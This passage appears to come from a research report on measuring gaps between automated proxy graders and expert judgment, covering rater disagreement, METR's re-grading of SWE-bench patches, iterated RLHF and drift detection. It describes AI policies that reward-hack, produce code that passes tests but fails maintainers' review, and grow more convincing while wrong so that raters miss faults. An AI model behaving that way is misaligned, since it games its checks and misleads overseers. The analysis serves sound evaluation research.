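So far we have assumed that each rater holds one view of each answer. Guerdan and colleagues study cases where a single rater considers several ratings correct, which they call *rating indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, which makes the rater pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues instead propose asking for a *response set*, every option that could reasonably apply. On a yes-or-no question, a rater can then answer "yes", "no" or both.

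Suppose that 40% of physicians think an answer is clearly acceptable, 30% think it is clearly unacceptable, and 30% could defend either verdict. If the undecided physicians choose at random, the pass rate is 55%. If they fail any answer they doubt, it is 40%. A change in how physicians handle doubt can therefore move the pass rate by 15 points, even if the answer and everyone's opinion of it stay the same. Response sets, which record every verdict a physician could defend, don't change between the two cases. In both, 70% of physicians include "acceptable" and 60% include "unacceptable".

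The forced-choice figure of 55% could also arise if 55% of physicians were certain the answer is good and 45% were certain it is bad. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions say what to do when several ratings seem right, such as choosing a "maybe" option added for that purpose. The difference matters to a company deciding what to do about a split, because physicians who are certain the answer is bad have more reason to object than physicians who could accept either verdict.

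The same effect can make a worse automated judge look better. One judge might have the same response sets as the physicians but fail the answer whenever it is in doubt. Under forced choice, it would pass the answer 40% of the time, 15 points less than physicians who choose at random when in doubt. A second judge that is never in doubt and passes the answer 55% of the time would appear to match the physicians perfectly, even though only 55% of its response sets include "acceptable", compared with 70% of the physicians'.

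In their preprint, Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Eight commercial language models served as judges and answered each item ten times in each format. The team picked the judge that agreed best with human raters on various measures, then checked how well it filtered out bad outputs and estimated how common they were.

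The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so the team simulated the human response sets by varying the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. If people call 20% of outputs toxic and this probability is 0.3, then 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 44% of their response sets include "toxic". The team could estimate the probability directly for the models, and they varied the human value over the range of those estimates. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, the model estimates ran from 0.10 to 0.53.

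On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second from last under forced choice. Measured against the simulated response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions. In the published version, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report a similar maximum loss of 31%. Rankings did not always change, and on one inference task the usual measure still identified the best judge.

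These results show how badly forced choice could mislead if people handle doubt somewhat as the models do, but not how often it does, because nobody asked the human raters which ratings they would have accepted. Part of the problem remains even if people are never in doubt, because the judges can be. When the team set the probability of human doubt to zero on the fluency task, one common measure still selected a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 points further off than the best judge's.

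Collecting response sets for every item may be unnecessary. A version of the method that used only 100 items with both kinds of rating chose judges almost as well as one with complete information. The company could therefore add a second question to 100 of its physicians' ratings, asking whether the opposite verdict would also be reasonable. This would take some extra effort, but the answers would help the company distinguish individual physicians' doubt from disagreement between physicians.

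### The gap depends on the choice of target

If a split survives these tests, the gold judgment has no value until someone decides how to combine the different views. Suppose 60% of raters belong to one group and 40% to another. At an early checkpoint, both groups approve 70% of the model's answers. At a later one, the larger group approves 90% and the smaller group 40%. The average is then

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

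so it has not moved, although the smaller group's approval has fallen by 30 points.

Calculating the gap for other targets requires knowing how opinions are distributed on each answer. Suppose the members of each group agree with one another about every answer, and both groups approve the same answers at the early checkpoint. Suppose also that the proxy passes 75% of answers at both checkpoints.

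| Target | Early approval | Later approval | Early gap | Later gap | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all raters | 70% | 70% | 5 points | 5 points | 0 |
| Majority verdict | 70% | 90% | 5 points | −15 points | −20 points |
| Larger group | 70% | 90% | 5 points | −15 points | −20 points |
| Smaller group | 70% | 40% | 5 points | 35 points | +30 points |

All four rows describe the same answers and opinions. Rating more answers would make the estimate in each row more precise but wouldn't bring the estimates closer together. A company should choose its target before seeing the table, because otherwise it could report whichever drift it liked.

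Averages and majorities can both miss the change. Suppose instead that opinions vary within the groups. At the early checkpoint, 70% of raters in both groups approve each answer. At the later one, 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group approve each answer. Overall approval is 70% at both checkpoints, so a majority of all raters accepts every answer, and the overall disagreement rate is 42% both times. At the later checkpoint, though, two raters disagree 18% of the time within the larger group, 48% within the smaller group, and 58% across groups. The company can see this only if it has recorded who gave each rating.

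#### Arguments for the average and the majority

The average counts every rater equally and needs the fewest ratings to estimate, since one per answer is enough. It also falls when an answer loses support, even if most people still accept it. But one group's gain can offset another's loss, and when groups diverge, the average depends on who is on the panel. If the later panel in the example were split 50-50 instead of 60-40, the average would be 65%, and the company would find a 5-point fall caused by recruitment.

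A majority verdict suits decisions that need a single answer, such as whether the model may answer a type of question. A few careless raters rarely change the verdict. But a majority of 51% counts the same as one of 99%, and a minority that always votes together can lose on every contested answer. In the table, the majority verdict is the larger group's verdict.

#### Arguments for separate groups and the full distribution

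Reporting each group separately shows the 30-point fall and lets the company limit how much any group may lose, but each group's result is less precise because it rests on fewer ratings. If 160 of the 400 ratings at each checkpoint come from the smaller group, each from a different rater, the smallest fall the company can reliably detect in that group is about 15 points. With only 40 ratings from the group, it is 30 points. To detect a fall from 70% to 60%, the company would need about 350 ratings from the group at each checkpoint. It can get more ratings by making the group's share of raters larger than its share of the population, then giving each of those raters a smaller weight in the overall average.

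Reporting results by group also requires choosing the groups. Aroyo and colleagues limited their categories to keep recruitment and analysis manageable, and they expect that finer ones would reveal more. But each further division leaves fewer raters per group and creates more chances of a false positive, and people within a group still differ. Reporting groups separately also doesn't settle what to do when one group's approval rises and another's falls. A rule that no group's approval may fall protects minorities, but it also lets any group block a change, even if its objection rests on a factual mistake.

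The full distribution keeps the most information. In the example with unanimous groups, 70% of the early answers please everyone and 30% please nobody. If the smaller group approves only answers that the larger group also approves, 40% of the later answers please everyone, 50% please only the larger group, and 10% please nobody. The distribution shows that the model has moved toward answers that divide people, even though the average stays at 70%.

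Pavlick and Kwiatkowski favor the full distribution of ratings as the target, which requires many ratings per answer. Careless ratings will be mixed in with real opinions unless the company first removes the noise it can find. In the example where opinions vary within groups, even the full distribution doesn't show the change, because every answer has 70% approval at both checkpoints. To judge whether the gap has reached its limit, the company must still reduce the distribution to a single number, such as the share of answers that at least a third of raters reject, and the choice of number again favors some raters over others.

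### Who counts as an expert?

Each of these targets assumes a population of raters. For content that end users must agree with, Kraus and Kroll argue that developers should train and evaluate models on data representing those users' preferences. By that standard, the experts might be the ones in error on the 34% of DICES conversations where they and the crowd differ. The opposing argument is that users can't judge flaws they don't notice. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved more of a model's answers after the model was trained, although the answers were barely more accurate. Patients could just as easily approve of a reassuring answer that omits a warning.

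Both arguments can be right about different parts of the same answer. A pharmacist can judge better than a patient whether a dose is safe, but the patient can judge better whether the instructions are clear. The patient also has at least as strong a claim to decide whether the relief is worth a small chance of a serious side effect. A company can ask each group about the part it knows and report the results separately, but it would still have to weigh them to reach an overall verdict.

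Credentials only partly settle who belongs in the expert group. Emergency physicians and family doctors are both experts, but if they differ about when a feverish child should go to hospital, the gold judgment depends on how many of each are on the panel. If the company instead admitted only physicians who agree with an existing reference panel, it would reduce the disagreement rate but also exclude anyone with a well-founded objection to that panel's view. A fairer entry test would use only questions with established answers, such as those about known drug interactions.

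## What happened when maintainers re-graded code that had passed its tests?

The proxy–gold gap also appears in software, where a project's *maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes enter its code, may reject a change that passes every test. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. Their proxy was the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Their gold judgment was whether maintainers would accept ("merge") the same change. On average, the grader's pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate. The gap was 24.2 points after METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected human-written code.

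METR compared five released models rather than checkpoints from one training run, so the change in the gap from older to newer models is only analogous to drift. Measuring that change still raises the same statistical problems as measuring drift.

### How METR measured the gap

For each problem, the model receives the code from before the fix and a description of what is wrong, and it writes a *patch*, or set of edits. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark on new models, the grader then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

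METR took patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Epoch AI's runs. It recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the grader. They accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing who had written it.

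The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged to fix the problems. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but didn't say which ones or that the projects had already merged them. All 47 had passed the grader. The maintainers accepted 32 (68%).

In METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 harder tasks, and METR's own staff judged none of the passing patches they reviewed ready to merge. The study had no human-written patches for comparison, so nobody could tell how much of that result came from strict reviewers.

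### What dividing by 68% assumes

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The grader's scores stay the same, because every human patch had passed it. If P is the grader's average pass rate and M is the maintainers' average acceptance rate, the two published gaps are

P − M = 34.9

P − M/0.68 = 24.2

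Solving these gives P ≈ 57.6% and M ≈ 22.7%, so the maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests. Dividing by 0.68 raises this to 58%, which leaves 42% that they would still refuse. METR rounds that 42% to "roughly half".

The adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 68% and specificity of 100%, which assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches but never accept a bad one. If they accept some bad ones, the true gap is larger than 24.2 points.

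Maintainers of other projects have accepted bad patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant improvement or made the main workload slower. If 30% of the AI patches accepted in METR's study were also bad, only 15.9 of the 22.7 points would come from good patches. Dividing by 0.68 would then give 23.4% and a gap of 34.2 points, almost the same as without any adjustment. The true share of bad patches in METR's study is probably lower, since a reviewer can judge many bug fixes by reading them but usually has to measure a change in speed. But METR's maintainers could not run the tests, which may have made bad patches harder to catch.

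The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. METR concedes that the maintainers may have recognized some human patches from the project's history, and that AI code often has a recognizable style. This could have made them more lenient with the human patches and harsher with the AI patches, and either effect would exaggerate the gap. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 developers were less willing to accept an AI-written refactor (a reorganization of code that keeps its behavior) than a human-written one, and 21 were more willing, although both refactors had passed their automated checks. For new tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. These figures overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and also asked about additional human explanation.

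METR made a third assumption, that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the grader, although they did not review most of these. In a separate check of 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, METR found one problem on which the tests had rejected valid code. If maintainers would have accepted the same share of all failed patches (3.7%), the adjusted gap would fall only to about 22 points. But one case in 27 is statistically consistent with a rate as high as 19%, which would reduce the gap to about 12 points. METR also did not choose the 31 patches at random.

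OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, had five engineers review each suspect task, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct code because they require details missing from the instructions, while others check too little and pass incomplete fixes. The 30% estimate does not apply directly to SWE-bench Verified, which is a different benchmark and had been screened by humans for unfair tests.

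### How uncertain the 68% is

METR's standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap treats the 68% as exact. With only 47 human patches, the standard error of that percentage is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) = 0.068

so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The table recalculates METR's results at both ends.

| Acceptance rate for human patches | Adjusted acceptance of AI patches | Gap | Widening of the gap per year |
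|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 41.3% | 16.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 68% (METR's estimate) | 33.4% | 24.2 points | 9.6 points |
| 81% | 28.1% | 29.6 points | 12.6 points |
| No adjustment | 22.7% | 34.9 points | 15.5 points |

Combining both sources of uncertainty raises the standard error from 2.7 to about 4.3 points and gives an interval of roughly 16 to 33 points. Reviewing the other half of the human patches would have narrowed the interval with little extra work, since the baseline contributes more to the uncertainty than all the AI patches do.

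There is a gap even if the baseline is not exact. For the adjusted gap to disappear, the true acceptance rate for human patches would have to be 22.7/57.6 = 39%. At that rate, the maintainers would have accepted about 19 of the 47 human patches, but they accepted 32.

METR calculated its standard errors by resampling individual patches, which treats the five models' attempts at the same problem as independent. This method also doesn't account for which maintainer gave each verdict, even though there were only four maintainers. The baseline partly offsets the second problem, because the same four people judged the human patches, so a generally strict maintainer lowers both acceptance rates.

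### Why did maintainers reject code that had once been merged?

There are at least three possible reasons for the 15 rejections of human patches. The maintainers may have made mistakes or been inconsistent, the projects' standards may have risen since the original merge, or today's maintainers may have different tastes from the people who first approved the code.

The size of the gap depends on which explanation is right. If the rejections were random mistakes about good code, the adjustment is appropriate and the gap is 24.2 points. If maintainers have lasting differences of taste and the target is their average verdict, no adjustment is needed and the gap is 34.9 points. If standards have risen, some of the old patches are unacceptable today, so 34.9 is again the better figure for today's standards. The adjusted figure would still measure how AI patches compare with human patches that were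 merged in the past.

The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. The rejected patches must therefore have averaged at least 69%, even if every accepted patch scored 100%. If every accepted patch scored at least 80%, about eight of the 15 rejected patches did too. METR concludes that the last stage of acceptance is partly subjective.

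That seems right for patches that were nearly finished, but the ratings don't show whether a maintainer who rejects a patch over its variable names is acting on a passing mood, a lasting preference or a new rule. About seven of the human patches also scored below 80%, so the maintainers saw more than minor flaws in code that their projects had merged. They may have lacked context from the original discussion, or the code may have been worse than the people who merged it believed.

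METR reports no repeated reviews that could separate a maintainer's own inconsistency from disagreement between maintainers. It divided the scikit-learn patches at random between two maintainers, and the other projects had only one reviewer each.

Other studies of code review suggest that both noise and lasting differences matter. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 49,694 reviews from the OpenStack and Qt software communities. Reviewers gave opposing scores to 15–37% of the patch revisions studied. When positive and negative scores were equally strong, the project merged the patch 71% of the time on average. If METR's maintainers each rejected 32% of good patches at random, two of them would disagree on 44% of good patches, somewhat more than in either community. Some of the 15 rejections could therefore have had reasons that other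 maintainers would share, such as newer standards. However, OpenStack and Qt reviewers work publicly and may hesitate to contradict one another.

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), researchers contacted developers who had disagreed with the majority about whether a patch was correct. Of eight who looked again, five changed their verdict and three kept it. One of those three pointed to a small difference that other people might ignore. Eight developers are too few to estimate reliably how much of the disagreement was noise and how much was conviction, and being asked to look again may itself have made people doubt their first answer.

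Differences of taste do not explain the whole gap for AI patches, though. METR repeated its analysis counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so that a small objection about style would not make it fail. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points (standard error 2.0). Dividing the AI patches' success rate with maintainers by 85%, the share of human patches that reached about the same level, would leave a gap of about 18 points.

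Maintainers rejected some AI patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) quotes Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the software company Azul, who considers good or bad style a matter of the maintainer's opinion. That objection applies to rejections over style or conventions, but not to the rejection of a patch that leaves the original bug in place.

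### Was the gap growing?

METR fitted one straight line to the grader's scores by model release date and another to the maintainers' acceptance rates, then compared the slopes. The table gives its estimates, with standard errors in parentheses. A positive number in the last column means the grader's scores rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rates.

| Analysis | Average gap, in points | Widening per year, in points |
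|---|---|---|
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The average gap is well over three standard errors from zero in every row. Estimates of its yearly change range from a narrowing of 12 points to a widening of 24 points.

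The unadjusted gap widened by 15.5 points a year, which is more than three standard errors, but wrongful rejections would produce some of this widening even if the true gap were constant. The published slopes imply that the grader's pass rate rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers reject 32% of good patches, and the number of good patches rises as fast as the pass rate, their acceptance rate rises by only 0.68 × 28 = 19 points a year. The unadjusted gap would then widen by 9 points a year with no change in the true gap. The observed widening exceeds this by 6.5 points, which is less than one and a half standard errors.

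After the adjustment, the widening is 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A study with that standard error can reliably detect only a widening of about 15 points a year or more. Detecting a widening of 9.6 points 80% of the time would take about 2.6 times as many problems and reviews.

The estimated trend is based on only five models, and grading more patches would not fix that. METR's standard errors treat the choice of models as fixed, but removing GPT-5, the only one of the five that was not state of the art when released, reduces the estimated widening of the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments from 9.6 to 4.1 points a year. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Because GPT-5 was a late release with good test results, its weaker code makes the gap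 appear to grow faster, which may reflect one developer's choices more than a general trend.

The projects also seem to differ by more than chance, possibly because the grader's tests miss different things in different projects. The estimates for scikit-learn and Sphinx are 33.5 points a year apart, with a standard error of about 12.6. But Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so differences between projects can't be separated from differences between reviewers. Pytest's unusually large average gap may therefore reflect the project, its reviewer, or both.

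The kinds of faults in the patches also changed between models. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acceptance rose, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests without working properly. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failing the automated grader to being rejected only for code quality. If maintainers judge style less consistently than function, their error rates differed between the older and newer models, so one baseline cannot correct both equally well.

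METR also converted the scores into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on the grader's scores and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR considers it well supported that the grader greatly overstates the horizon, but the exact figures rely on extrapolation because most problems in the benchmark have similar lengths. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling time ran from −158 months to 2 months, so METR could not tell whether the two horizons were growing at different speeds.

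### Criticism and later work

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post from March 2026, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same five acceptance rates, that the models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. It compares three ways of predicting each model's acceptance rate from those of the other four. A flat line had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a line with one step and 0.0129 for a rising line.

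Five data points are too few to support this conclusion. Based on the square roots of these errors, the rising line missed by about 11 percentage points and the flat line by 10, a small difference with so little data. A true improvement could easily go unnoticed. In the blog's newsletter, *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), the author admits to a habit of calling a slight upward trend no trend. Readers of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong objected that METR had mixed mid-sized and flagship models and had not tested the newest ones. If acceptance was flat, the gap widened as fast as the grader's scores rose, by 28 points a year. METR's estimate for leading models alone is 4 points a year, and the data do not clearly rule out either number.

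Joel Becker, a METR researcher on the study, is more optimistic. He argues that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. That may be true of the models' general ability, but the study cannot show that maintainers' acceptance is rising nearly that fast.

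METR limits its claims to what test scores indicate about usefulness. The models had one attempt at each problem, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. It used one benchmark and one software setup for running the models. Maintainers ignored whether a patch included proper tests, which made the review easier than usual in that respect. The most recent model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

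METR also checked whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient over repeated rounds of reviewing the same problem. It found no evidence that they did. The estimated change was 1.6 percentage points per round, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so a shift that would add up over several rounds is still possible.

The closest later work, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), takes a different approach. It presents a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and listed what a patch must do before they would merge it. Tests and language models then check each patch against those requirements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set of 150.

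These scores do not replicate METR's result, because the maintainers set the criteria but do not judge every patch. FrontierCode is a more demanding proxy, but its gap from expert judgment also needs to be measured. Cognition reports 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, though this is the company's figure for its own benchmark.

One of its tasks also shows how taste can enter an automated score. The task is to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, but the patch fails because those lines would go to the wrong place if someone later changed where warnings are sent. Another maintainer might have accepted the patch and asked for a cleanup later.

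## Can a proxy be kept corrected when small gaps cannot be seen?

The code review study could not establish whether its gap was growing, and a company training a medical model will often be in the same position. An optimist would argue that a gap too small to detect with 400 physician verdicts per checkpoint is usually too small to do much harm, and that a growing gap soon becomes hard to miss. At HealthBench's disagreement rate, the chance of detecting a true drift is 24% at 6 points, 80% at 13.4 points and 99% at 20. Physicians also judge the model's current answers, so their verdicts reveal the grader's errors where training is exploiting them. The company can retrain the grader on every new batch of verdicts without waiting for a significant result.

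*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives this argument a theoretical basis. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually improves the attributes in the proxy at the expense of the others. In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. Total utility rises at first and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify the conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off. But if the person changes the proxy at regular intervals, the robot can produce value even under adversarial assumptions about its behavior. However, the person chooses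 each new proxy based on the current state of the world, while the company sees its model's quality only through a few hundred noisy verdicts.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic suggests that researchers could write a rubric for work that is hard to measure, optimize for it, and refine it until it is hard to exploit. He also expects models to improve gradually enough for developers to adapt their safeguards. As evidence, he reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned during 2025, and that simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehavior. His main measure, which he calls very imperfect, is itself a proxy that comes from language models testing and judging other models.

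### What happened over repeated rounds

Developers have corrected reward models during training for years. The system in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) could retrain its reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, using new human labels on the policy's current outputs. The new labels helped with summarization but not with simpler style tasks. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the policy starts writing different kinds of answers. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes three rounds that combined quick patches for newly discovered exploits with slower retraining on human preferences.

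Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how the gap changes over four rounds of training a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a small reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. With the best settings, the gap narrowed each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under all the settings they tried.

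The reward model did best when it learned from the labels of all rounds, not just the latest. The policy did best when it started each round from the original model. When it continued from the previous round's policy instead, it could not recover from early overoptimization, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A company that repairs its reward model may therefore also have to return to an earlier checkpoint of the policy, because the policy keeps behavior it learned from the faulty reward model.

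A proxy can be partly corrected without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is still likely to write. Retraining with these weights made the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers and led to a higher final reward than standard training. But reweighting can't help if the policy has begun to write answers unlike any in the old data.

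Retraining can also fail. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy writes the very answers on which developers retrain the reward model, so it influences that model's future errors. They show that a policy that took this into account would maximize

proxy reward + effect of the answer on the reward model's future scores

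The second term is typically negative for an overrated answer, because labeling that answer correctly would lower the scores of similar answers later. Standard training leaves this term out, so the policy learns to produce overrated answers, and retraining on them can reinforce the errors it exploits.

In a small simulation where true quality was known, the policy first approached the best answer and then drifted away, even though the reward model received correct labels throughout. This was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. The reward model also kept only the 50 most recent answers, while the best reward models in the study by Wolf and colleagues kept all answers. This may partly explain why the two studies differ.

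Adding the missing term prevented the collapse in the simulation. In a test with a one-billion-parameter language model, the corrected policy won 63.2% of comparisons with the standard one, excluding ties. But that version calculated the correction from the simulated rater's preferences, which a real company could not do for every answer. A version that estimated the correction won 54.6%. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 for this result from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.057, so the evidence for the practical version is weak.

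### Small drifts add up

Suppose the gap grows by 3 points from each checkpoint to the next, and the company has 400 verdicts per checkpoint and a floor of about 13 points. It could compare each checkpoint with the previous one or with a fixed starting point:

| Checkpoints since the start | Total drift | Chance of detection, compared with the previous checkpoint | Chance of detection, compared with the start |
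|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6 points | 10% | 24% |
| 3 | 9 points | 10% | 47% |
| 4 | 12 points | 10% | 71% |
| 5 | 15 points | 10% | 88% |

Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one is nearly useless. After ten checkpoints, the gap would have grown by 30 points, but the company could expect only about one significant result, which it might easily dismiss as a false alarm.

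Comparing each checkpoint with the start works much better, with an 88% chance of detecting the drift at the fifth checkpoint. If the drift is steady, fitting a straight line through all the checkpoints works better still, with an 80% chance of detection at the fourth checkpoint and 96% at the fifth. To avoid frequent false alarms, the company might test each comparison with the start at the 0.5% level, but this lowers that method's chance of detection at the fifth checkpoint to 63%.

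Extra ratings are especially valuable at the starting checkpoint, because every later comparison uses them. Rating 1,600 answers there instead of 400 would lower the floor from 13.4 to 10.6 points. The physicians should also re-rate some of the starting answers at each later checkpoint, to reveal any change in their standards.

The optimist can therefore answer this objection, but only if the company also compares the model with checkpoints older than the last one. Even then, the company will often find the drift only after the gap has grown by 9 to 15 points. Whether that much growth matters depends on how the model's answers are used, not on how many physicians the company could afford.

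### Averages hide rare, severe failures

Suppose one answer in 1,000 recommends a fatal dose, and the grader passes all of them. This adds only 0.1 point to the average gap. A spot check of 400 answers has a 33% chance of including at least one such answer:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ = 0.33

If one answer in 1,000 recommends a fatal dose and the physicians overlook 12.9% of such answers, their chance of finding one in a sample of 400 falls to 29%. Even if they found none, the true rate could be as high as 7 in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, a model that answers a million questions a day would recommend a thousand fatal doses a day, so a gap far too small to detect matters a great deal in this case.

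An average can miss less extreme changes too. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores as well as their averages. Once the policy had moved far from its starting point, the distributions grew further apart in every round, including later rounds where the averages had come closer together.

Repeated checks help with rare failures. If the fatal doses persist through ten checkpoints, ten spot checks of 400 answers each have a 98% chance of including at least one. A targeted search needs far fewer ratings. If a filter flags 1% of all answers and catches 80% of the fatal doses, 8% of the flagged answers will contain one. Physicians who read 50 flagged answers will then have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. They should record how serious each fault is, because a "fail" doesn't distinguish a fatal dose from a missing reference.

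The outputs that people read can also be chosen in other ways. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a baseline method in which people label the pairs of outputs that several reward models disagree about most. Leike describes an automated auditor that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving. But such filters can miss failures that nobody anticipated, and reward models that share a blind spot will agree on the pairs it affects, so those pairs won't be selected for people to label.

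Finding a failure also helps only if there is time to correct it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and they prove this under certain conditions. Because the result covers only fixed objectives, developers might still avoid a catastrophe by changing the objective in time, but a record of fixing harmless failures doesn't show that they will.

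The tolerable gap may also shrink as models become more capable. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have so far been better aligned on several measures, but the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. If a company gives its model more responsibility without lowering its detection floor, a gap that was once too small to matter can become dangerous and still be too small to detect.

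### Training may favor answers that physicians misjudge

The optimist assumes that a growing gap will eventually show up in the ratings. But if training makes bad answers more convincing, the physicians' pass rate can rise along with the grader's. Suppose physicians pass 90% of acceptable answers at both checkpoints, but the share of unacceptable answers they pass rises from 20% to 45%:

| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
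|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate | 70% | 76% |
| Physicians' pass rate | 64.8% | 70.2% |
| Answers that are truly acceptable | 64% | 56% |
| Measured gap | 5.2 points | 5.8 points |
| True gap | 6 points | 20 points |

The measured gap has hardly changed, although the true gap has more than tripled. Retraining the grader on these verdicts could make the problem worse by teaching it to pass the same convincing but unacceptable answers. Each round would remove only the faults that physicians notice.

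Physicians' ratings may become less reliable as training proceeds. In earlier experiments, people accepted more wrong programs and reading answers after training than before. The company can detect such a change by planting answers with known faults. If physicians used to pass 20% of them and now pass 45%, the ratings have become less reliable, even if the measured gap looks stable. The company has to keep adding new kinds of faults, because training will favor whichever ones physicians still miss.

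Leike accepts that this kind of checking will become harder. Developers can still read and understand the outputs of current models. Once they can't, he writes, many current methods will no longer work in the same way, and improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He hopes that automated researchers, whose work people can still check, will help solve this problem. A reader commenting on his post objects that closely related models would make correlated errors, so they might not catch those errors when checking one another's work.

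### Noisy labels can introduce new errors

Even if every physician is right on average, random mistakes in their verdicts can introduce new errors into the grader that the policy can exploit. Suppose the policy can write answers in 20 styles, half the answers in each style are acceptable, and the company corrects its grader using 400 verdicts, 20 for each style. At HealthBench's disagreement rate, the corrected pass rate for each style has a standard error of about 15 points. The grader will overrate some styles by chance, and training will move the policy toward the most overrated one. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the correction would create a gap of about 28 points.

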